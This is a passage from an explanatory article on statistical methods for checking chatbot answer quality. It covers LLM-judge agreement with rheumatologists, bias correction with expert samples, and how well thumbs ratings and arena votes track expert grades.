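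Verbal labels for agreement values don't help much. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect", but Honda and Ohyama note that the scale's creators acknowledged its cut-offs were arbitrary. The labels were designed for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply them to AC1. For grades with a natural order, such as 1 to 3, researchers can use AC2, a weighted version of AC1 that counts grades of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than grades of 1 and 3.

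### How the judge compared with the rheumatologists

Wilhelmi and colleagues used AC2 to measure how closely their LLM judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss:120b, agreed with each rheumatologist on the 100 answers that all three had graded.

| Scale | Answers with the judge's top grade | AC2 with rheumatologist 1 | AC2 with rheumatologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95.3% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Patient-centredness | 70.4% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
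| Correctness | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Completeness | 63.7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Patient-readiness | 21.9% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The judge graded 14.9% of all answers as partly correct and 6.0% as incorrect. Its correctness grades agreed fairly well with the rheumatologists' grades, but its patient-readiness grades did not. It rated 21.9% of all answers as fully ready for patients, while the two rheumatologists gave that grade to 93% and 86% of their sample. The rheumatologists agreed well with each other on every scale (AC2 from 0.60 to 0.97), so the problem was probably the judge rather than the scale. The judge also agreed poorly with the one rheumatologist who checked agreement with the guideline (AC2 of 0.38). A company therefore has to validate an LLM judge separately on each scale it uses.

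The correctness result is encouraging, but agreement on new answers could be lower because Wilhelmi and colleagues measured it on the same 100 physician-graded answers they had used to refine the judge's instructions. If the judge is right that 6.0% of answers are incorrect, a random sample of 100 would also contain only about six incorrect answers, too few to establish how often the judge recognises an error. LLM judges can miss errors that users catch. The judge also flagged 11 of the 6,291 answers as potentially unsafe, and both rheumatologists confirmed one of them, but nobody knows how many unsafe answers it missed.

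Users rated 42.5% of the answers, about ten times the highest share among the chatbots described earlier. Many of these users had heard about the chatbots from their rheumatologist or a patient organisation, and they knew they were taking part in research. Of the 2,671 ratings, 2,481 were likes and 190 were dislikes.

The paper's main text doesn't cross-tabulate likes against correctness, so it can't show whether likes tracked accuracy, but its totals do limit how many errors the dislikes could have caught. If the judge's error share is right, the log contains about 377 incorrect answers. Even if all 190 dislikes fell on incorrect answers, users would have left about half of them without a dislike. The true share is probably much higher, because 125 of the dislikes gave "insufficient" as the main reason, which leaves at most 65 for factual inaccuracy and every other complaint.

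### Correcting an LLM judge with a small expert sample

If an LLM judge makes mistakes, the accuracy percentages it produces are biased, and grading more answers won't fix that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. With that judge, a chatbot that is 50% accurate scores 60% and one that is 90% accurate scores 84%, so a 40-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 24 points.

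Prediction-powered inference corrects such a bias with a small set of expert grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general method for combining plentiful machine predictions with scarce reliable measurements. For an average, it is closely related to what survey statisticians call the difference estimator:

estimated accuracy = average judge grade over the large set + average of (expert grade − judge grade) over the small set

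Each grade is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In a hypothetical example, the judge grades 10,000 answers and marks 88% of them correct. Experts and the judge then both grade another 400 answers drawn at random from the same log.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 332 | 8 |
| Experts: incorrect | 28 | 32 |

On these 400 answers, the judge's figure is 90% and the experts' is 85%, so the average difference is −5 percentage points. Applying that difference to the judge's 88% for the whole log gives a corrected estimate of 83%. This is lower than the experts' 85% because the judge's grades suggest that the 400 answers were slightly better than the rest of the log.

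The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s_d² / n + s_j² / N)

where n is the number of expert-graded answers, N is the number in the large set, s_d² is the variance of the differences between expert and judge, and s_j² is the variance of the judge's grades. In the example this is 1.96 × √(0.0875 / 400 + 0.1056 / 10,000), or about 3.0 points. The experts' grades alone have a margin of 3.5 points, and narrowing that to 3.0 would take about 556 expert grades. So the judge has saved the experts about 150 answers. That is useful, but it doesn't make the experts unnecessary. Treating the judge's 10,000 grades as if experts had given them would produce a margin of only 0.6 points around 88%, a very precise figure that is probably five points too high. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planning a study on that basis makes the required sample look smaller than it is.

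A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge had wrongly passed 50 of the 400 answers and wrongly failed 30, the average difference would still be −5 points, but the margin would grow to 4.4 points, wider than with no judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to set how much weight the judge's grades get, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0. At a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the experts' grades, and at 1 it is the same as the original method's. The more accurate the chatbot, the better the judge must be for the original method to help. When 85% of answers are correct, the judge must disagree with the experts on fewer than about 13% of answers, and when 95% are correct, on fewer than about 5%.

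The method assumes that the expert-graded answers are a random sample of the answers the judge graded. A stratified sample meets this condition only within each stratum, so the company should calculate a corrected estimate for each stratum, then average the estimates, weighting each by its stratum's share of the log. Testing thumbs ratings also requires separate corrections. If a confident tone misleads both users and the judge, the judge will grade thumbs-up answers in particular too high, and a single correction for the whole log would leave part of that error in place.

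When the expert-graded set can't be a random sample, Lee and colleagues recommend a different correction, which uses the judge's two error rates:

estimated accuracy = (judge's share correct + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The correction is valid even if the proportion of errors differs between the expert-graded set and the log, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This is a strong assumption when experts grade only rated answers, because the errors that users notice may also be easier for a judge to detect. The correction can also be less precise than prediction-powered inference, which is the better choice for a random sample. In the example, q₁ is 332/340 and q₀ is 32/60, which gives an estimate of 81% with a margin of about 5.5 points.

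The expert grades used to correct the judge must also be separate from those used to design it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that using the same data for both makes the judge's errors look smaller than they are and the margins too narrow. The German study's 100 answers would have this problem. The simplest remedy is to refine the judge's instructions on one set of expert-graded answers and calculate the correction on another. If there are too few grades to divide, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to use the same small set for both training and correction. In the paper's tests, this was more precise than reserving part of the set for training. The method is designed for models that software can retrain automatically, so it would be awkward for a judge whose instructions people revise by hand.

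A correction for one model's answers may be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of sharing one set of expert grades across several models. If a new version of a chatbot makes subtler mistakes, the judge will miss more of them, and the old correction will make the new version look more accurate than it is. Each version therefore needs its own expert-graded sample. The same paper warns that corrected estimates and their margins of error become unstable when there are few expert grades, so these samples can't be very small.

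## Calculating the association between ratings and grades

Once experts have graded the sample, each answer with a settled grade falls into one of four cells in a table of ratings against grades. A thumbs down counts as a signal that the answer is wrong.

| | Experts: wrong | Experts: right |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | a | b |
| No thumbs down | c | d |

Each letter is a count of graded answers, weighted by their sampling weights. The bottom row can include either the thumbs-up answers alone or both the thumbs-up and unrated answers. A company should calculate both versions because they can give very different results.

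### Four measures and what each is for

precision = a / (a + b)

sensitivity = a / (a + c)

specificity = d / (b + d)

phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Precision is the share of thumbs-down answers that are wrong. A team needs it when deciding whether to have people review those answers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that got a thumbs down, which matters to anyone using thumbs-down ratings to find a chatbot's errors. Specificity is the share of right answers that did not get a thumbs down. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when wrong answers get a thumbs down no more often than right ones, and 1 when every wrong answer and no right answer gets a thumbs down. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and phi the "Matthews correlation coefficient".

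In the earlier invented example of 100 rated answers, users disliked 10 wrong and 10 right answers and liked 20 wrong and 60 right ones. Precision is 50%, sensitivity 33%, specificity 86% and phi 0.22.

Phi alone can mislead, because different patterns of ratings can produce the same value. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If users dislike 80 of the wrong answers and 180 of the right ones, phi is 0.41. If they dislike only 18 answers, all of them wrong, phi is also 0.41. Reviewers who read the disliked answers would find most of the errors in the first case, but would spend most of their time on right answers. In the second case, they would read only wrong answers, but would miss 82 errors.

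Phi also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In every row of the next table, users dislike 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so they are equally good at telling the two apart.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Precision | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.15 |

Foody (2023) explains in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that if the grades are perfect, sensitivity and specificity don't change with the share of wrong answers, but precision does, and phi can. Phi may therefore fall after an upgrade only because the chatbot makes fewer errors, so a lower phi alone doesn't show that users have become worse at spotting them.

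### Ratings and grades for BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Xu and colleagues analysed the ratings up to mid-November and had crowdworkers judge about 15,800 of the bot's messages as good or bad, with each message graded by majority vote of three crowdworkers. The chatbot is obsolete, but the paper is still a useful example because it gives the size of each group of messages as well as the grades.

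| User's reaction | Messages in log | Graded | Judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% |

Weighting the four thumbs-down groups by size gives 49% good across all disliked messages. This figure and those in the next table are calculated from the paper's counts; the paper does not report them. Here, "bad" replaces "wrong".

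| | Rated messages only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 51% | 51% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 6% |
| Specificity | 63% | 99% |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Among rated messages, the users' ratings and the crowdworkers' judgements were moderately associated. Users disliked 84% of the bad messages they rated. But they left most bad messages unrated, so only about 6% of all bad messages in the log got a thumbs down. Users disliked 2% of all messages while 18% were bad, so even if every thumbs down had been given to a bad message, only 11% of the bad messages would have received one.

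Crowdworkers judged 62% of messages bad when users had given "off topic" as their reason, but only 30% when the reason was "other." A company with little time for review would do better to start with the "off topic" messages.

Percentage agreement between ratings and grades can be misleadingly high, as it can between two graders. If we count a message without a thumbs down as one the user accepted, the rating and the grade agree on 82.0% of all BlenderBot messages. They would have agreed on 81.9% if nobody had ever clicked thumbs down.

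The same difficulty affects another of the paper's results. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on users' thumbs ratings alone and tested it on messages where all three crowdworkers had agreed. It matched the crowdworkers on 80.7% of them. Removing ratings from users who often disagreed with the classifier raised this to 82.0%, and training on crowdworkers' judgements instead raised it to 88.8%. The improvements are informative, but the 80.7% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test messages were good, because a classifier that called every message good might score nearly as well.

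These figures reflect judgements of a message's general quality, not its accuracy. The graders were not experts, and the paper reports that they called messages bad for being inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or repetitive, or for ignoring the previous message. Users chose from a similar list, and neither list had a category for false statements. Both groups could easily have rated a fluent, relevant message as good even if it contained a wrong date. The phi of 0.44 is best read as the association between two judgements of quality, and the association between ratings and accuracy could be much weaker.

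The association also varied with the kind of conversation. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. The paper's feedback rates for each type give a phi among rated messages of about 0.47 in standard conversations and 0.37 in adversarial ones. Crowdworkers judged 91.7% of liked messages good in standard conversations but 80.9% in adversarial ones, perhaps because people who try to provoke a chatbot click thumbs up when they succeed.

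The paper's counts are not fully consistent, since its summary of the log implies about 62,400 thumbs up instead of 51,338. Recalculating with the rates in that summary still gives a phi of 0.44 for rated messages.

Leaving out the sampling weights distorts the results far more. Crowdworkers graded every message rated "inappropriate" but only one in 425 unrated ones. Counting each graded message once lowers phi among rated messages from 0.44 to 0.37. Across all messages, it raises phi from 0.12 to 0.37 and sensitivity from 6% to 70%, wrongly suggesting that users flagged most of the bot's bad messages.

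### The ceiling on phi

Phi can reach 1 only if the share of thumbs-down answers equals the share of wrong answers. If users dislike 7% of answers and 21% are wrong, some wrong answers must lack a thumbs down, however well users judge. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* shows in a short derivation that phi is highest when one of the two disagreement cells, b or c, is empty.

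 That 2019 paper finds the minimum in the same way, by emptying one of the agreement cells, a or d. If p is the smaller of the two shares and q the larger, the highest possible value is

phi_max = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

and, as long as the two shares add up to no more than 1, the lowest is

phi_min = −√[pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q))]

*A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives the same bounds. Under these bounds, phi can cover the whole range from −1 to 1 only if users dislike exactly half of the answers and exactly half of all answers are wrong.

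In the German rheumatology study, users disliked 7.1% of rated answers, and the LLM judge graded 20.9% of all answers as less than fully correct. If the rated answers were as accurate as the rest, phi must lie between about −0.14 and 0.54, so a result of 0.40 would be close to the maximum. The maximum also depends on which grades the company counts as wrong. If it counts only the 6.0% of answers graded incorrect, the maximum rises to 0.91.

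In *Measuring Dependence between Events*, Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) consider this a serious defect in phi. Their example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892 and 1893, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The death rate was about twelve times as high without vaccination, yet phi is only 0.23. Given the totals in that table, phi could be at most 0.28.

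They recommend two other measures, Yule's Q and Cole's coefficient. Yule's Q is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), and for a positive association Cole's coefficient equals phi divided by its ceiling. For the smallpox data, Q is 0.86 and Cole's coefficient is 0.83. The same calculations for BlenderBot give:

| | Rated messages only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Ceiling on phi | 0.65 | 0.31 |
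| Cole's coefficient | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Yule's Q | 0.80 | 0.67 |

These alternatives can make ratings look better at finding errors than they are. Both equal 1 whenever every disliked answer is wrong, even if users miss most of the errors. In the German study, if every dislike had gone to an answer that was less than fully correct, Cole's coefficient would have been 1, even though users would have caught only about a third of those answers. Pohle and colleagues describe phi as suitable for measuring how close two events are to being the same event. A company that wants to use thumbs ratings in place of accuracy grades needs to measure this, so phi remains a reasonable choice if it is reported with its ceiling. Cole's coefficient is more useful for finding out whether accuracy affects users' clicks at all.

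### Correcting for selective grading

Medical researchers have a similar problem when doctors perform biopsies mainly on patients with abnormal scans. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
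| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so those patients probably had about 50 cancers instead of five. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, takes this into account:

corrected sensitivity = n₁e₁ / (n₁e₁ + n₂e₂)

For thumbs ratings, n₁ is the number of thumbs-down answers in the log, and e₁ is the share of those graded by experts that had errors. The symbols n₂ and e₂ are the same quantities for answers without a thumbs down. In the medical example, the corrected sensitivity is 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

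With a stratified sample, this correction is the same arithmetic as using the sampling weights, and the BlenderBot figures above were calculated this way. Thumbs-up and unrated answers need separate error shares if experts graded a different fraction of each. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* extends the correction in this way to a breast cancer test with three results (positive, suspect and negative).

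Other corrections include inverse probability weighting, which weights each graded case by one divided by its chance of selection, and multiple imputation, which fills in the missing grades several times from a statistical model. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) adds two methods that resample the graded cases to rebuild a full-sized dataset. In the paper's simulations, the new methods performed about as well as the established ones, so a company with a simple stratified sample has little reason to use anything more complicated than the weights.

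All of these methods assume that an answer's chance of being graded depends only on recorded information, such as its rating. Random sampling within strata guarantees this. If engineers pick the thumbs-down answers that look most obviously wrong, even precision will be too high. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the precision of a medical test stays unbiased if selection depends only on the test result, but not if it also depends on other information about the patient. The company can still correct for selection that depends on other information if it has recorded that information. For example, if it sends experts more medical answers than travel answers, it can calculate the weighted counts within each topic and add them up.

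The correction becomes unreliable when experts find very few errors among the answers without a thumbs down. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the sensitivity would be 77% if two cancers were found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 87% if one were found, and 100% if none were. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among the patients examined would have reduced it to 70%.

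Low rating coverage makes this worse. In the earlier invented log of one million answers, the true sensitivity is 1%. If experts graded only 30 unrated answers, they would have about an 8% chance of finding no errors, and the estimated sensitivity would then be 67%. Finding one error would lower the estimate to about 2%. Grading more unrated answers is the remedy, because no formula can make up for errors missing from the sample.

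### Margins of error when users rate repeatedly

Pohle and colleagues provide confidence intervals for phi with independent observations and with time series, but neither fits a log in which some users rate many times. Resampling whole users, as described earlier for error shares, also works for phi:

1. Draw users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, and take all of each drawn user's graded answers.
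2. Rescale the weights so that each stratum again adds up to its known total in the log.
3. Recalculate the four counts, precision, sensitivity, specificity and phi.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results for each measure.

If every BlenderBot message were independent, the 95% interval for phi among rated messages would be roughly 0.42 to 0.46. If a few users supplied many of the ratings, a design effect of 4 is plausible, which would double the margin and widen the interval to 0.40 to 0.48. The conclusion would be the same here, but with a few hundred graded answers, the wider interval could include 0 when the narrower one does not.

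Resampling users isn't always possible. Wilhelmi and colleagues recorded 1,534 sessions but had no user accounts, so one patient could appear in several sessions. An analyst could resample sessions instead, which is better than treating answers as independent but could still give intervals that are too narrow. Users also gave feedback at a higher rate in longer sessions, so the ratings are probably concentrated in fewer sessions than the average of 4.1 answers per session suggests.

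Resampling can't make up for having too few missed errors in the sample. If experts found no wrong answers among the unrated ones, no resample will contain any. Cronin and Vickers tested this in simulations of 5,000 patients in which doctors verified 10% of cases. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

### When the graders make mistakes

The calculations so far treat expert grades as correct. Grader errors can make the association look stronger if users make the same mistakes, or weaker if they don't. Foody worked through both cases for a general yes-or-no test, and the next table restates the counts as thumbs ratings. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are actually wrong. In the last two columns, graders misjudge 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

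| | Perfect grades | Errors unrelated to users' errors | Errors shared with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down, graded wrong | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Thumbs down, graded right | 180 | 170 | 90 |
| No thumbs down, graded wrong | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| No thumbs down, graded right | 720 | 650 | 730 |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Phi | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

When graders' errors are unrelated to users' errors, phi falls from 0.41 to 0.26. Most answers are right, so a 10% error rate marks 90 right answers as wrong, and users had no particular reason to dislike those. When the errors are shared, phi rises to 0.73. That column is an extreme case, because every grading mistake falls on an answer that users also misjudged, but it shows how misleading a high correlation can be. In another of Foody's simulations, a test no better than a coin toss appeared to have a phi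 of up to 0.65, because it had the same errors as a reference standard that was wrong 30% of the time.

The mistake that chatbot users and graders are most likely to share is accepting a wrong answer because it is fluent and confident. Graders who do this miss errors but rarely mark a right answer as wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example with the same pattern, in which the reference test detects only half of typhoid cases but never gives a false alarm, and the test under study has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests miss cases independently, the apparent sensitivity of the test under study is still 80%. If they tend to miss the same cases, with a correlation of 0.4, its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%. A company could likewise conclude that its users catch nearly all errors because its graders overlooked the ones that users missed.

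Unrelated errors are fairly easy to correct if the company knows how often its graders are wrong. The earlier error-rate correction for an LLM judge also works for human graders when applied separately to each rating group. In the middle column of the table, it lowers the error share from 34.6% to 30.8% among thumbs-down answers and from 12.2% to 2.7% among the others. These are the true values, so phi returns to 0.41. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three published methods of this kind, all of which require known error rates and independent errors.

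When graders and users make the same mistakes, the same correction makes the estimates less accurate. In the last column, it raises the error share among thumbs-down answers from 65% to 69%, further from the true 31%, and gives an impossible error share of −11% for the others. A negative share shows that the assumption has failed, but a weaker overlap between graders' and users' errors might not produce one. A better safeguard is to have a second panel look up every factual claim in a random sample of thumbs-up answers that the first experts passed. Errors that sounded right to both the user and the first experts will be among the answers being sampled.

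## What published comparisons of users and experts have found

As of December 2026, no published study appears to cross-tabulate thumbs ratings with expert-checked accuracy for the same chatbot answers, so a company that runs the message-level test has no direct benchmark for its result. The BlenderBot 3 figures come close, but their graders were crowdworkers judging general quality. The other evidence comes from websites where people vote between two answers, a Microsoft study of its Copilot chatbot, and medical studies in which users and experts gave separate verdicts.

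### Experts re-judging public votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or clicks "tie" or "both are bad". In their paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the votes by having graduate students at UC Berkeley judge 160 of these comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

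Two later studies repeated the comparison on related sites. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) covered questions about images and used PhD students as the experts. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covered code and used two programmers with more than five years' experience. They ran each program and tried it out before choosing, with a limit of ten minutes.

| Study | What people voted on | Battles re-judged | Users agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
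|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Answers to any text question | 160 | 72.8% to 83.1% | 79.4% to 89.8% |
| Chou and colleagues | Answers about images | 100 | 72% (ties excluded) | 77% (ties excluded) |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Programs that users could run | 470 | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

A company can roughly convert these percentages to compare them with its own phi coefficient. If the left-hand and right-hand answers each win about half the time, phi is twice the agreement minus 1, so 72% agreement corresponds to a phi of 0.44, and 83.1% to 0.66. For code, Zhuo and colleagues report Cohen's kappas of 0.61 and 0.72 between users and experts, and 0.67 between the experts.

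How often experts agree with each other matters as much as how often they agree with users, because users can't be expected to agree with experts who disagree among themselves. Chiang and colleagues found a difference of 5 to 10 percentage points between the two agreement rates, which they attribute mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They attribute disagreements among experts mostly to questions with no single right answer. But the 5 to 10 points are an average over two very different match-ups, both involving GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model.

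| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Users agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

In battles against Llama-2-13B, users agreed with the experts about 14 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. In battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference was only about one point, and expert 2 agreed more often with the users than with expert 1. Llama-2-13B may have made more errors for users to miss, which could explain the larger gap. Chance could also explain some of the contrast, since even 160 battles would leave a margin of error of 6 or 7 points on each rate of user-expert agreement.

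In both match-ups, users chose GPT-4-Turbo less often than either expert did, which supports the idea that they missed errors in the weaker model's answers. The match-ups were also lopsided. Setting ties aside, someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with the experts in at least 82% of battles, and more often than users did in all four comparisons. Users couldn't do this because they didn't know which model was which. Agreement would probably be lower for two versions of the same chatbot, because large differences in quality make it easier to agree on a winner.

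GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with the experts in 76.3% to 81.0% of battles, about as often as users did. All these models are now obsolete. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, and users may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

Users did best on code, where their votes matched the experts' as often as the experts matched each other. This is probably because users could run the programs and see whether they worked, which they can't do with an answer such as a historical date. Most LLM judges also predicted users' votes better when given the results of running the code, with GPT-4o improving from 54.6% to 63.8%.

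The code result may also make ordinary users look more accurate than they are. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise to supply some of the votes, and told them to hold conversations of at least two exchanges. The re-judged battles came only from conversations with at least two turns, so these volunteers may have cast a large share of the votes in the sample.

### Why a vote is not a thumbs rating

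When people vote between two answers, a disagreement between the answers can alert them to an error. A visitor who sees both 1893 and 1919 given as the year women in New Zealand won the vote knows that at least one is wrong and may look up the date, while a user rating a single answer of 1919 gets no such warning. This is a reason to expect thumbs ratings to track accuracy less well than votes do.

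Users and experts can also vote differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If both answers give the same date, 1893, the voter can choose only on style, and an expert with different taste may choose the other answer, though neither is mistaken. If both answers are wrong, the winner is still wrong, and voters can record that only with the "both are bad" button, the closest thing on these sites to a thumbs down.

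The experts' task also differed from accuracy grading, because they chose the answer they preferred instead of grading each one as right or wrong. Chou and colleagues' PhD students did this, as did the programmers who re-judged code. The programmers could see whether the code ran, and Zhuo and colleagues explain most of the programmers' disagreements by differences in how working programs handled inputs, error messages and interaction. Only the Berkeley students were told to check facts, and they too recorded a preference between two answers.

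None of the three studies shows how many winning answers were accurate. If users and experts both prefer the better organised of two correct answers, their agreement rises even though there was no error for users to recognise. The 72% to 86% agreement in these studies therefore doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

### A much less favourable re-grading

In an undated article attacking LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, Surge AI says its team re-examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells human-labelled data and model evaluations to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they stop trusting free public votes and pay for expert evaluation instead. The company doesn't say in the article who re-examined the votes, how it selected them or how it treated ties.

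The treatment of ties makes a large difference. With only two possible votes, coin tosses would produce 50% disagreement, so Surge AI's 52% would mean that the votes carried no useful information, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies. With ties included, Chou and colleagues found that users and experts disagreed on 44% of battles, while their experts disagreed with each other on 41%. If Surge AI also counted ties, its result is much less of an outlier than it first appears, and a sample of closely matched models could explain some of the remaining difference.

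The article gives two examples that readers can check, which makes them more useful than its percentage. According to the winning answer in one, a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which actually has nearly twice the area. In the other, the winning answer misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*, while the losing answer placed it correctly. These examples show that wrong answers can beat correct ones, but not how often they do.

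### Agreement on averages

Users can agree with experts about which model is better even when they often disagree about single answers. Chou and colleagues had four PhD students label 516 battles and used the labels to calculate a score for each model. They compared these with scores calculated from users' votes. Both sets of scores came from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is

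P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the two models' scores. The correlation between the users' scores and the experts' scores was 0.88, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. Yet on single battles, users and experts agreed only 72% of the time.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a user's vote matches an expert's in 72% of battles, whichever models are competing. A model that experts prefer in 80% of its battles would win 63% of users' votes, and a model that experts prefer in 20% would win 37%. The ranking would still be correct, but the difference between the models would shrink from 60 percentage points to 26.

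This works only if users' mistakes don't favour a particular model. If one model is better at making wrong answers look convincing, more votes will not correct its advantage. Surge AI describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for the leaderboard, that responded to "what time is it?" with bold text, bullet points and emojis.

High correlations are also easier to get when the models differ widely. Chou and colleagues compared models ranging from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to much weaker open models. Small differences between models are measured less reliably. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers found that removing under 0.3% of the votes could change the top-ranked model on most platforms. A company comparing two successive versions of its chatbot is usually looking for a small difference.

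The Microsoft study *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared actual thumbs ratings with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether Bing Copilot had completed the user's task, averaging both by work activity. It used two random samples of US Copilot conversations from January to September 2024, each containing about 100,000 conversations. The first was drawn from all conversations and the second from those with at least one thumbs rating. An LLM sorted the conversations into 332 work activities, such as editing documents. For each activity, the team calculated the share of conversations in the first sample in which the task was judged complete and the share of ratings in the second that were positive. Across activities, the correlation between the two shares was above 0.75.

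This is encouraging evidence that a company can use thumbs ratings to find the kinds of task its chatbot handles badly. By both measures, Copilot did poorly on visual design and data analysis, and well on writing. But users can easily see when a chatbot has failed to produce the picture they requested, while a wrong date in a fluent paragraph is much harder to notice. The judge was also told to assess whether Copilot completed the task, not whether its facts were right.

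The correlation also doesn't show whether the thumbs rating on a single conversation is informative. Suppose Copilot completes 90% of writing tasks and 40% of design tasks, and users give a thumbs up to 90% of writing conversations and 40% of design conversations, regardless of whether Copilot completed the task. The averages match, but phi is 0 within each activity. If both activities are equally common, phi for the combined data is 0.27, entirely because of the difference between writing and design. A company can check for this by calculating phi separately for each type of task.

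Tomlinson and colleagues warn that people doing some tasks may be more critical than people doing others, and they rely mainly on the random sample because of possible selection bias in the ratings. They also cite a test on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in which the completion judge's kappas with two human annotators were 0.29 and 0.12, and the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.25. Averaging can cancel out such noise, so the low agreement doesn't invalidate the correlation, but it makes the judge a poor substitute for expert grades on single answers.

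The judge also read users' later messages, so some of the correlation may come from complaints that influenced its verdicts.

### Two percentages from the same chatbot

Several medical studies report that users were satisfied and that experts found the chatbot accurate. These results don't establish that users can judge accuracy, because they are only overall percentages for satisfaction and accuracy.

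*Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training* (Herschbach, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2025) studied 28 physicians practising counselling techniques at a German university hospital. Each physician held two 20-minute text chats with a simulated patient while the system commented on their techniques, such as asking open questions or showing empathy. An expert later checked 1,108 of these exchanges and found the system's comments fully correct in 876 (79%), partly correct in 70 and wrong in 162. The physicians rated the comments only once per chat, on a five-point scale. In 46 of 55 responses (84%), they agreed or strongly agreed that the comments were accurate.

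Herschbach and colleagues describe the two findings as aligned. The percentages are close, but 79% is a share of single exchanges and 84% is a share of verdicts on whole chats. A correlation requires pairs of judgements about the same thing, and these percentages don't show whether the physicians gave lower ratings to the chats that contained more errors.

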